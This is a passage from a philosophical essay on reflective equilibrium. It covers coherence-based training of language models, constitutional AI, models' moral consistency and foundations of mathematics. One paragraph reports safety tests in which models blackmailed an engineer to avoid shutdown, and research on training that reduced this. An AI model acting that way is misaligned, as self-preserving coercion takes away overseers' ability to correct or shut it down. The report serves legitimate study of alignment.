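Singer complained that the method leaves too many of our original prejudices in place. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with two deliberately unambitious ways of revising one's views. In the first, called streamlining, a person finds the smallest set of her commitments from which the others follow, and then accepts exactly what that set implies. In the second, she changes nothing if her commitments are consistent, and otherwise gives up one of them at random.

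The test covered 11,250 set-ups, which combined 225 sets of inferences with 25 starting points and two weightings. It measured how far people moved from their starting points, how often contradictions remained and how simple the final views were. With one weighting, the model did worse than the simple procedures on the first two measures and about the same on the third, but with the other it did better on all three. The weightings that did well generally put most of the weight on account and systematicity.

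Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative, but the results support only the weaker claim that it need not be if we choose suitable weights. Faithfulness is the only one of the three measures that ties a person to her original views, so it isn't surprising that she moves further from them when it counts for less. Moving further also need not improve her views. Beth, for example, moved away from a principle that many philosophers accept and toward one that few accept.

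*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), a larger study, compared the original model with three variants across a wide range of weights and starting points. It measured how well they produced consistent views and how often they reached global optima and full equilibria. The results depended so heavily on the details of each set-up that the study drew no general conclusion about how well the variants perform. Anyone using such a model has to choose one for the particular problem.

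### What the models leave out

Seven sentences are very few. Freivogel notes that when Rechnitzer applied reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle, she needed more than a hundred elements, which would allow about 5 × 10^47 sets of commitments, too many for any computer to check. A program can change one sentence at a time, as the simulation of Rawls's citizens did, but with so many sentences nobody could tell whether it had found the best result. Language models trained for coherence also avoid an exhaustive search.

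The first model can't add new cases either, because its pool of sentences never changes. It could include Thomson's case, in which the bystander can turn the trolley onto himself, only if that case had been in the pool from the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter allow new cases, but they don't let anyone revise an old verdict, which is what Thomson did after thinking of this case.

Background theories enter the model only through its list of inferences. The step from s2 to the verdict on the hospital, for example, relies on the fact that another patient will die. Beisbart and colleagues suggest treating the inferences as valid given the background theories the person accepts. But the inferences are fixed, so the person can't discover that a background theory was false. For example, the model can't represent a slaveholder learning that slaves are not content, only his state before or after he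 learns it.

The model also gives every commitment equal weight, even if Beth is far surer that it is wrong to cheat the transplant list than that it is wrong to comfort a patient with a lie. Beisbart and colleagues say different strengths would be easy to add, but they left them out to keep the model simple. How strongly someone holds a judgment still wouldn't show how credible it is, which was Brandt's objection.

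The models do not specify which answers are right. The scores depend only on how the sentences are logically connected, so seven sentences defending slavery would get the same scores as the seven about lying if they had the same connections. To test whether the process leads people toward the truth, a researcher would have to label certain sentences as true, give the starting judgments some chance of being correct, and count how many were correct at the end. The example of the two witnesses suggests that the outcome would depend mostly on how reliable the starting judgments were and whether their errors had a common source.

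## Language models that adjust answers and principles

Beth and Clara had only seven sentences to reconcile, and nothing in their model depended on what the sentences meant. Language models can answer thousands of moral questions in ordinary English. Engineers already have ways to make a model's answers consistent with one another and with a set of written principles. Reflective equilibrium also requires changing a principle when it conflicts with a judgment we are more confident in, and people still make most of those changes.

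### Fitting answers to one another

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then train this pretrained model to be a helpful assistant, usually with examples and ratings from people. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* whether the pretrained model could supply the ratings instead.

Their method, internal coherence maximization, takes a list of claims and looks for the set of true-or-false labels that fit together best. To score a set of labels, a program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. It then subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same sum as correct. The score is

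U = α × (sum of the logarithms of these probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

where α is a weight, initially 50. Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims like these:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Rigging the tests of a program is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than rigging the tests.

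The best labels are "true" for claims 2 and 4 and "false" for the others. They are consistent, and each is easy to guess from the rest because they all fit one idea of harmlessness.

The penalty is often too weak to ensure this result. Suppose the model gives each of those four labels a probability of 90 percent. The logarithms add up to −0.421, so the score is −21.1. Labeling all four claims true is absurd, but the model may predict that pattern even more easily. If it gives each of these labels 95 percent, the logarithms add up to −0.205. After we subtract 4 for the contradictions (the formula counts each of the two pairs twice), the score is −14.3, which is still better. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so their program also repairs them directly.

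A thousand claims have 2^1000 possible sets of labels, far too many to check, so the program searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick any claim and give it the label that is most probable given the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labeling the two claims involved and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
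5. Return to step 2.

Early on, the program accepts some changes that lower its score, which helps it leave a set of labels that no single change would improve. Beth could not leave such a set, because she made only changes that raised her score.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels and tested them on new questions. The table compares these models with models trained on correct labels or, for the assistant's replies, on human labels.

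| Task | Accuracy with the method's labels | Accuracy with the comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
| Checking solutions to school math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) |

People got only about 60 percent on the blog posts. For helpful and harmless replies, the correct answer was the majority vote of four people, while each human label used in training came from one person. The result shows that the model's labels matched majority opinion better than one person's labels did, not that the model was better than people at identifying harm.

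The researchers also trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. Another Anthropic model assigned the scores, so this comparison too depends on the preferences Anthropic had already trained into its models.

The method fails when nothing in the model's training points to the idea we have in mind. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned it. The model's labels were no better than chance. The labels were coherent, but they fitted an ordinary idea of a good poem.

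The starting labels mattered much less, and accuracy fell only moderately even when all of them were wrong. In the simulations, by contrast, people with different starting points usually reached different equilibria. The results differ because the pretrained model has already learned which things go together, and the labels gradually change to fit what it learned. Its training text therefore plays a role like that of a person's upbringing.

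### Why coherence can improve accuracy

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work and connect it explicitly with reflective equilibrium. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set. In theory the order of the answers does not matter, but a real language model's probabilities depend somewhat on it.

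Their example is about sauces. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to a person's habits, where I have set the rare combinations at 0.1 percent:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Something else on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 30% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ketchup on fries | 0.1% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Something else on fries | 0.1% | 17.4% | 17.4% |

Mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise for burgers alone (34.9 versus 30.2 percent), and ketchup is a better guess for fries alone. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, so it is the most coherent answer to the two questions together.

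To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling. The program repeatedly picks a question at random and draws a new answer to it, using the probability of each possible answer given the current answers to all the other questions. Before each draw, it can raise these probabilities to a power β and rescale them. A larger β favors the most likely answers more strongly. In the long run, the program produces each set of answers with a frequency proportional to 2^(βχ), provided it can get from any set to any other by changing one answer at a time.

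Reaching the long run can take a great many redraws. If the program starts with mustard and ketchup and redraws the burger answer, it picks mayonnaise about once in 350 tries. With β at 2, it does so about once in 60,000. Answers that support each other are hard to give up one at a time, and the same may be true of a person's convictions. Thornwell, for example, could hardly have changed either his view of masters or his reading of Paul while keeping the other.

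Qiu and colleagues tried the technique on school math problems with a very small model. Over 40 rounds its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent, but the best round in each run averaged 46 percent, so runs typically continued past their best round. On new problems, accuracy rose from about 30 to 40 percent. After many rounds the text sometimes became unnatural. The researchers recommend stopping early, which is easy when we can check the answers and see them getting worse, but nobody has a similar way to check moral answers.

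Another of their experiments shows how coherence can expose a falsehood. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of related math problems, and also deceptive solutions that were wrong but meant to convince. A tiny model that judged the solutions directly gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. But when they measured how much more probable the solutions in a group became when taken together, the increase was larger for the honest ones. A deceptive solution has to avoid truths that would reveal its error, and those truths often appear in the solutions to related problems. Thornwell's position would be harder to expose this way, because most of the beliefs around it supported it.

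### Where the correct answers would come from

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem covers procedures that use some checked answers along with many unchecked questions, and that favor answers to which the model assigns high probability. It implies that the accuracy guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities match the process that generates the correct answers as closely as possible. Qiu and colleagues note that the result concerns a worst-case lower bound, and that they haven't shown the method beats its rivals in practice.

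A related result makes the guarantee more concrete. If someone has checked the answers to N randomly chosen questions, then with probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

Here G is −2χ* + log₂ e, and χ* is the coherence of the correct answers. Suppose N is 1,000 and δ is 5 percent. If the model gives the full set of correct answers a probability of 1 in 2^20, the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 70 percent. If the probability is 1 in 2^100, the guarantee falls to 36 percent, and without any checked answers there is no guarantee.

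We can check arithmetic by calculating, but researchers have so far mostly checked answers to moral questions by asking people. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei ran internal coherence maximization on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." They compared the results with a sample of 2,024 judgments from a crowdsourced collection of about 1.7 million. All four models they tested were fairly small, and each agreed with at least 81 percent of the judgments. They did better than ordinary chatbots and about as well as models trained on human labels.

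They also used a set of questions called ETHICS, which was made with English speakers recruited in the United States, Canada and Britain and leaves out cases on which people disagreed too much. The method raised one model's accuracy from 67 to 96 percent on the questions about everyday morality, but only from 49 to 60 percent on the questions that stand in for utilitarianism, which are about which of two experiences is more pleasant. The high scores measure agreement with a particular group of people on questions that this group found fairly easy.

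A third test combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, such as women or members of a religion, to see whether models would deny a right to some of them. The error rate was 12 percent for pretrained models, 10 percent for chatbots and 4 percent with coherence maximization. Half of the statements said that a group has a right, and half said that it should have it. A model that denies a statement of the first kind may be accurately describing the law somewhere, so only the second kind clearly tests its moral answers. All the models made fewer errors on the second kind. Coherence maximization helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, perhaps because the people who wrote the training text disagree on these subjects.

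To apply the theorem to ethics, we have to say what the source of correct answers is. If it is what most people think now, coherence maximization seems good at recovering it, but most people can be wrong. If it is what people would think after ideal reflection, or moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, nobody knows how closely a model trained on existing text matches it. This is Brandt's objection again, because the theorem expresses his demand for initial credibility mathematically but doesn't establish whether our moral beliefs meet it.

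Qiu and colleagues consider whether their method could settle on answers that are coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has absorbed so much knowledge that most falsehoods will conflict with it. They add that new observations have almost always exposed mistaken ideologies, such as the defense of slavery, by conflicting with them. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one best equilibrium.

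The reply is persuasive about conspiracy theories but less so about slavery. If a model were trained only on the sermons, laws and newspapers of South Carolina in 1850, Thornwell's answers might well be the most coherent ones it could give. The text might include a hesitant judgment that a trader did wrong to take a child from its mother. That judgment would be hard to predict from the others, so the program would tend to relabel it to match them, removing the one judgment that might have led to a better view of slavery.

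Real models learn from far more varied text, including Douglass's autobiography and the abolitionists' pamphlets. This variety is an advantage over a single upbringing, and it partly substitutes for asking other people. But Neuman (2026) warns in *Justice After Identity* that the training text is not a democratic sample of human experience. Literate and well-connected people write more, English dominates many collections, and descriptions of marginalized groups often come from outsiders. Few of South Carolina's slaves could write, so they wrote only a tiny share of the surviving text.

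### Fitting answers to principles

Coherence maximization uses no written principles, but in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers start by writing a list of them, called a constitution. They have a model draft an answer, criticize it using one of the principles, and rewrite it, and they train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and the developers use these judgments instead of human ratings for further training. Wen and colleagues suggest that coherence maximization could make these judgments, with people checking that the model understands the constitution as its writers intended.

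When a model's answer conflicts with a principle, this method changes the answer and keeps the principle. That is half of what Rawls described, since he also allowed principles to be revised to fit judgments about cases. Kant would not have objected to changing only the answer, because he did not let judgments about cases alter the duty of truthfulness.

Standard constitutional training also ties a model to one set of principles. A hospital and a primary school may want different ones, and retraining a model for each is expensive. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to apply whatever principles someone gives them. In a single response, the model writes a draft, criticizes it against each principle and produces a final answer. In the first stage of training, the model imitates examples that a larger model helped to write. In the second, it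 earns rewards when the final answer follows the principles better than the draft. A comparison with the original model's answers discourages bad drafts that are easy to improve.

The training used 125 principles, such as being friendly, and the tests used 16 others. A judge model compared the trained models' answers with those of untrained models that had the same principles in their instructions. Across five models, it chose the trained models' answers 82.5 to 94.7 percent of the time. That range fell to 66.8 to 86.9 percent when the untrained models were also instructed to criticize and revise their drafts. In a smaller test of one model, a majority of human raters preferred the trained model's answers in 85 percent of 158 comparisons.

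The trained model did better partly because it revised its drafts more often. When both it and the prompted model had revised, the trained model's win rate ranged from 55 to 83 percent across the five models tested, and for two of them the difference could be due to chance. Its answers were also about twice as long on average, but its advantage remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. Against a model given ordinary constitutional training, it won about 77 percent of the time on principles new to both.

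Bell and colleagues also gave the model they tested harmful principles, which it followed in less than half a percent of cases, about the same as before training. Earlier safety training evidently outweighed the new instructions, somewhat as a firm conviction can outweigh a principle. But the model only declined to apply the harmful principles and had no way to propose better ones.

Giving a model reasons for its principles, as well as examples of good behavior, may help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure seen in tests with fictional dilemmas, where models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of trials, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test.

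Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that training on good responses to dilemmas reduced the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3 percent. The researchers also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas of their own. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

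We want a principle to settle cases that nobody considered when writing it, and the advice data seems to have had a similar effect. The dilemmas in the data were other people's, yet the model behaved better when it faced dilemmas of its own. This is good evidence that reasons can carry over from one kind of case to another, but it doesn't show whether the reasons are good, since a slaveholder's son could also learn his father's principles more thoroughly by hearing the arguments for them.

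### Revising the principles

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that training language models already resembles wide reflective equilibrium but lacks its most important feature, the ability to revise principles. Developers start from messy human judgments, filter them, organize them with principles and test the results. But the constitution containing those principles is fixed. A model may interpret a principle flexibly, as the US Supreme Court interprets the Constitution, but it can't amend one. Brophy thinks principles should be open to revision when they give bad results in new cases, and that allowing this would make the process more legitimate.

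This is a fair description of a single round of training, but over several years the companies have revised their principles a good deal. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some of them based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a long document that explains the reasons for most of what it asks. One of its arguments was that a model can learn the wrong lesson from narrow rules. If a model must always recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this isn't in the person's interest, it may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

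That argument has the structure of wide reflective equilibrium. It changes a principle based on a judgment about a case, that the recommendation is sometimes unhelpful, and a background theory about how training generalizes. The theory also has some independent support, since experiments such as those of Kutasov and colleagues can test it.

OpenAI has revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, partly in response to the public. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions, and compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI made some of the changes this suggested and rejected or postponed others. In a separate revision a year later, explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganized the document around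 five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover.

So the step that Brophy found missing does take place, but outside the training process and at the companies' discretion. Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models, and OpenAI consulted members of the public. But each company decided which objections should count, so any resulting equilibrium is the company's.

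Cases could also have a more direct influence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay written mostly in 2024, compares a language model to a judge. A judge faced with a new dispute looks for a pattern in the written rules and earlier decisions. When several rules fit the earlier decisions equally well, she chooses among them by asking which is more just or makes better policy. She gives her reasons, and her decision becomes a precedent for later judges. The meaning of a rule becomes clearer as judges apply it to different cases.

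Caputo therefore wants to combine constitutional AI with case-based methods. In these methods, researchers collect examples and people's verdicts on them, and a model reasons from the examples most similar to the case at hand. Suppose the constitution permits lies that save lives. The examples might include the man who lied to the hospital to get his brother a transplant, and the verdict that he did wrong. A model could then infer that the rule needs an exception, even though nobody had written one.

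However, the analogy with law has the drawback that precedent binds judges to follow some decisions they think are wrong, whereas a considered judgment is only a provisional fixed point. The views of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people diverged under a rule similar to precedent. A collection of cases would need a procedure for overruling old verdicts and someone to run it.

Neuman suggests that language models might support a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium by comparing principles, inventing counterexamples, pointing out inconsistent judgments and restating a conflict from several points of view. Thomson needed years to think of the case in which the bystander can turn the trolley onto himself, whereas a program could produce thousands of variations in an afternoon. Neuman worries that a model may also produce a polished reconciliation where people still disagree.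 A model trained to sound calm and inclusive could recommend a compromise whatever the dispute, and so hide the fact that someone has to give way.

### When a model agrees with its constitution

In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium about its core values, in which Claude endorses them after careful thought. The company also acknowledges that, because it trains Claude on the constitution, Claude's endorsement is not strong evidence that the company got things right.

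A language model's endorsement of the principles it was trained on is evidence that they are good only if a model trained on bad principles would endorse its principles less often. Suppose a model trained on good principles would endorse them 95 percent of the time. If a model trained on bad principles would also endorse its principles 95 percent of the time, an endorsement would not change the odds that the principles are good. If the second figure were 50 percent, an endorsement would nearly double those odds.

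Researchers could estimate this by training several copies of a model on constitutions that each contain a different bad principle, and counting how often the copies object to it. They could also show the constitution to models that had never seen it, though those models would have learned from much of the same text. The harmful principles that Bell and colleagues used don't provide this estimate, because they appeared only in the model's instructions, after its safety training was complete.

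If a model objects to part of a document it was trained to accept, its objection is more informative than its agreement would be, because the training can't easily explain it. The objection may point to a real conflict with something else the model has learned. Similarly, Angelina Grimké's opposition to slavery was harder to attribute to her upbringing than a defense of it would have been, since her parents owned slaves. Anthropic says it wants to hear about such objections from its models and might change its decisions because of them.

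### How consistent the answers are

All of this assumes that a model has reasonably stable answers to adjust. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models about four scenarios. For each scenario, they wrote three questions that appealed to duty, three that appealed to consequences and three that appealed to character. They translated the answers into formal logic and found contradiction rates of up to 78 percent between answers of the same kind.

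The 78 percent comes from a single scenario, in which you can comfort your dying mother, who has dementia, by telling her that her dead husband is at the grocery store. In that scenario, 7 of the 9 pairs of answers to the questions about duty conflicted. Across all four scenarios, 25 percent of the pairs about duty conflicted (9 of 36), as did 19 percent of the pairs about consequences (7 of 36).

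Even these rates may be too high, because the questions were not equivalent. One described the lie as violating the duty to be truthful and asked whether it was morally correct. Another described telling the truth as rigidly following a rule and asked the same thing. A sensible person might stress different considerations in response to each. In one pair of answers that Nokhiz and colleagues count as conflicting, a model wrote first that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and then that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her from harm. These answers differ in emphasis, but someone could easily hold both.

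A 2025 study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder provides better evidence of inconsistency. They compared the leading models of 2024 with samples of Americans on moral dilemmas. Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, and the models showed it more strongly than the people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether you should report a colleague's fraud and when asked whether you should stay silent about it.

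The two "no" answers contradict each other, and the consistency rule in coherence maximization would catch this if both questions were on the list. The program would then change one "no" to "yes", depending on which change better fitted the other answers. If those answers also favored inaction, the repair would make the model consistently biased.

Cheung and her colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. This fits with Alizadeh and colleagues' finding that pretrained models gave better moral answers through coherence maximization than chatbots did when asked directly. It also gives developers a reason to test a model's moral answers before and after each stage of training, as Neuman recommends. The best models now in use are well ahead of the ones in these studies and may be more consistent.

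Neuman also proposes a test of whether a model is applying a principle or repeating familiar opinions. Researchers would describe an imaginary society of Orins, Belans and Taves, giving the size, income, health and opportunities of each group, and ask the model to choose a policy. They would then replace the invented names with those of real groups and keep everything else the same. A model that applied Rawls's difference principle would favor the worst-off group in both versions. If its choice changed with the names, the difference principle could not explain its answers.

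## How far the mathematical and moral cases are alike

Researchers can train a language model to be coherent about arithmetic or ethics, but they can check only the arithmetic by calculating. This suggests that mathematicians are better placed than moral philosophers to justify principles by their consequences. The table compares the two cases on five points.

| | Mathematics | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
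| Starting judgments | Accepted theorems, and intuitions about numbers, sets or chance | Considered judgments about cases and principles |
| How widely people share them | Almost universally for simple arithmetic, much less for the axioms of set theory | Widely for some cases, but with lasting disagreement about many others |
| How people derive consequences | By proofs, which a computer can check | By informal arguments, usually with factual premises |
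| What can overrule a judgment | A contradiction, or a principle that seems more certain | A corrected fact, other people's experience, or a principle that seems more certain |
| Whether rival results can stand side by side | Yes, for rival set theories | In a seminar, but not when someone has to act |

### Observations and intuitions

Russell and Gödel thought that axioms are like laws of nature, organizing our intuitions as the laws of physics organize our observations. Ash and Clarke-Doane regard Russell's method as a form of reflective equilibrium. They object to the analogy that scientists largely share their observations, whereas people who study the foundations of mathematics do not share their intuitions.

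One of Ash and Clarke-Doane's examples from science is dark matter. The stars in many galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers infer that there is also matter we can't see, while a few propose changing the law of gravity instead. They disagree about whether dark matter, which would make up a quarter of the universe, exists, but they agree about the measured speeds. Ash and Clarke-Doane admit that observations depend partly on theory, since anyone who claims to see a fossil assumes that the earth is old enough to contain fossils. But scientists who disagree can usually fall back on a description they all accept.

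Mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct, but this doesn't show that they agree more than scientists do about what is true. Hardly anyone denies that the four color theorem follows from the usual axioms, although its proof relies on computer calculations too long for a person to check. Chess players also agree on which moves are legal, and this doesn't commit them to any theory about the world. Most mathematicians follow the rules they learned without asking whether the axioms are true. Ash and Clarke-Doane therefore look at the few who do ask, and find that they disagree about a great deal.

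The standard axioms imply the existence of an infinite number that the logician George Boolos thought "probably doesn't exist". He also doubted that anyone could give a reason that would settle the question. Infinite sizes come in an order, which begins ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and continues past every whole-number position. An endless sequence of these sizes starts with ℵ₀, and each later term is the size whose position in the order is the term before it. The number Boolos doubted is the first size larger than every term in this sequence.

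We might expect people to disagree about remote mathematical questions, just as pathologists disagree about difficult tissue samples, but they also disagree about basic ones. Few axioms look safer than the axiom that every whole number has a next one, yet the mathematician Doron Zeilberger denies it, and he does not think that numbers are a human invention. Ash and Clarke-Doane conclude that no mathematical claim is beyond serious dispute, so mathematics has no equivalent of the shared observations that scientists rely on. We therefore justify our beliefs in mathematics more as we do in philosophy than as we do in physics. Two people who each bring their views about foundations into equilibrium will often end up with incompatible axioms, as moral philosophers end up with incompatible principles.

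Physicists disagree about foundations too. At a workshop on quantum mechanics, Max Tegmark asked the experts which interpretation they favored. Thirteen chose the Copenhagen interpretation, eight chose many worlds, nine chose something else, and eighteen chose none of these or were undecided. They all accepted the experimental results but disagreed about how to explain them. Ash and Clarke-Doane think disputes about axioms are different because they are often about the intuitions themselves.

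Their evidence is mostly striking remarks, which can show that dissent exists but not how common it is. Zeilberger's dissent is also limited in practice, because it concerns numbers far larger than anyone will ever count to, and he would agree with everyone else about 600 + 600.

### Parsons's comparison with Rawls

The philosopher Charles Parsons uses Rawls's reflective equilibrium to describe mathematics, but leaves more room for this kind of agreement. In *Reason* (2009), he observes that any argument relies on some statements that seem plausible in themselves. We try to organize these statements into a system, and adjust particular claims and general principles to each other, much as Rawls described. Even when a statement seems self-evident, we have to decide whether to trust it in light of everything else we know.

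Parsons added that mathematical statements become less evident as they become more general and abstract. Elementary statements about small numbers are very hard to doubt, while the axioms of set theory depend more heavily on their consequences for justification. In the long argument over the axiom of choice, people adjusted both their principles and their judgments about particular cases. But new theories have given people little reason to revise elementary arithmetic.

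In ethics, we aren't always more certain of particular judgments than of general ones. Rawls found considered judgments at every level of generality, and many of us are surer that racial discrimination is unjust than we are about what the bystander should do in the trolley problem. So when a particular moral judgment conflicts with a general one, we can't assume that we should usually keep the particular one.

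Another difference is that moral judgments are easier to give up than mathematical ones, partly because less depends on them. As Føllesdal explains, John Stuart Mill attributed the reliability of mathematics to its tight organization. Mill thought that changing one part would mean changing most of the rest, and people have tested the rest many times in practice. If someone decided that 7 + 5 was 13, they would have to revise nearly every calculation they had trusted. When Thomson changed her mind about the bystander, by contrast, she could leave most of her other moral views as they were.

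### Whether agreement among experts is evidence

A defender of Gödel could say that the dissenters are a small minority and probably mistaken. Peter Koellner, for example, points out that a proposed axiom called projective determinacy has won wide acceptance among the set theorists who know the arguments for it. Donald Martin proved that one of the players has a winning strategy in certain infinite games, and the axiom extends this result to a much larger class of games. Projective determinacy contradicts the axiom of constructibility.

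Ash and Clarke-Doane reply that experts' intuitions often depend on their training. Martin wrote that individual mathematicians probably often accept an axiom just because they know it is standard. Koellner studied with Hugh Woodin, the most prominent advocate of projective determinacy, and might have had different intuitions if he had studied with Ronald Jensen, who saw much to like in constructibility. If students tend to adopt their teachers' views whether or not those views are true, the number of students who agree adds little evidence, just as the number of Thornwell's neighbors who agreed with him would have added little to the case for slavery.

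They also ask why we should expect true intuitions about sets to be widely shared. Evolution gives us a reason to expect most people's observations to be accurate, because animals that often misperceived their surroundings would have tended to die young. The few people who do misperceive things usually know it. A colorblind scientist believes that she is colorblind, not that everyone else is imagining colors. But Edward Nelson, a fine mathematician who doubted some basic principles of arithmetic, did not think his intuitions were defective.

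But training can't be the whole explanation. Jensen found that mathematicians from other fields quickly formed firm but divided opinions about rival set theories. He thought these opinions reflected an orientation that people already had. This makes training less important, but it doesn't help Koellner, since a person's own taste may be no better evidence than a teacher's.

Koellner also has a better argument than counting how many people agree. The case for projective determinacy includes many theorems about its consequences, and these are the same wherever a person studied. Training may influence how impressive someone finds them, but anyone can check the proofs.

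### Benacerraf's question

Even if everyone shared the same mathematical intuitions, we could still ask why they should be true. Paul Benacerraf raised this problem in 1973, complaining that Gödel's comparison of mathematical intuition with perception has little content unless someone explains how axioms "force themselves upon us as being true".

Ash and Clarke-Doane use the problem to separate justification from reliability. If we seem to see a sheet of paper and have no reason to doubt our eyes, we are justified in believing it is there. We can also explain why such beliefs are reliable, since light from the paper reaches our eyes and evolution has favored brains that interpret it well. Our belief that 1 + 1 = 2 may be justified in a similar way, because it seems obvious. But numbers don't reflect light, so we need another explanation of why our beliefs about them are reliable.

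Evolution doesn't easily provide one. If there is one lion on your left and another on your right, it helps to realize that there are two lions. But we can state that fact using only logical terms and a word for lions, without mentioning numbers as objects. An ancestor who understood it would have survived just as well if numbers didn't exist.

The same question arises about moral judgments. Thornwell's upbringing explains why he thought slavery permissible, and evolution may explain why seeing a child taken from its mother distresses us. Neither explanation mentions a moral fact. This problem is close to Brandt's complaint that nobody has shown our moral beliefs to be credible, but Benacerraf's version applies to mathematics as well. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane (2024) concludes that anyone who rejects moral facts because we couldn't know about them should reject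 mathematical facts too.

Paul Horwich thinks the two cases differ, because science uses mathematics all the time and has no similar use for ethics. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) answers that this argument needs a clear line between physical and mathematical things, and that modern physics doesn't provide one. Even if that answer fails, science can support only the mathematics it uses. Quine, who defended justifying mathematics by its use in science, dismissed the largest infinities as "mathematical recreation". Horwich therefore has a good reason to trust arithmetic and calculus more than ethics, but that reason doesn't extend to the disputed axioms of set theory.

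T. M. Scanlon rejects the demand for an outside explanation. In *Being Realistic About Reasons* (2014), he holds that mathematics and morality each have their own standards, and that claims which meet those standards can be true as long as they don't conflict with science. On this view, we don't need anything like perception to connect us with numbers or reasons. But Clarke-Doane points out that two rival moral theories could each be coherent and compatible with science. Scanlon's approach would seem to make both true, which wouldn't help someone choosing between them.

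### Realism and objectivity

Ash and Clarke-Doane allow that rival theories can both be true. They distinguish realism, the view that a subject describes a reality independent of us, from objectivity, which means that when two people disagree, only one can be right. People usually assume that the two go together.

Geometry shows how they can come apart. According to Euclid's parallel postulate, there is exactly one line through a given point that never meets a given line. This is true in Euclidean geometry but false in hyperbolic geometry, where there are many such lines. Someone can believe that both kinds of space exist whatever we think, and still find it pointless to ask which geometry is correct. (We can of course ask which one describes physical space.)

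Ash and Clarke-Doane extend this view, which they call pluralism, to set theory. On their view, there are sets for which the axiom of choice is true and other set-like things for which it is false, and both exist independently of us. This gives them an answer to Benacerraf. If we had grown up with different intuitions, we would have had true beliefs about different objects, so it isn't a coincidence that our beliefs are true. The answer requires that our intuitions determine what we are talking about, which is a disputed theory of meaning.

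Clarke-Doane makes an exception to pluralism for arithmetic, the part of mathematics where people agree most, and thinks only one answer can be right there. If a computer searched for a proof that 0 = 1 from the axioms of arithmetic, and stopped only if it found one, it seems that there must be a fact about whether it would ever stop. Otherwise there would be no fact about which theories are consistent, and a pluralist couldn't say which theories describe something.

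The view still has some odd results. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one ball is divided into pieces that form two, but some rival set theories rule the paradox out. Ash and Clarke-Doane accept that, on this view, whether such a division is physically possible depends on which set theory we use.

In ethics, pluralism would mean that there is one property of being what we ought to do according to utilitarianism and another of being what we ought to do according to Kant. Suppose the bystander ought to turn the trolley by the utilitarian "ought", and ought not to by the Kantian "ought". Both statements are true, but he still has to decide whether to turn it. He could ask which "ought" he ought to follow, but by each "ought", he ought to follow that one. Clarke-Doane concludes that even knowing all the moral facts wouldn't settle what to do.

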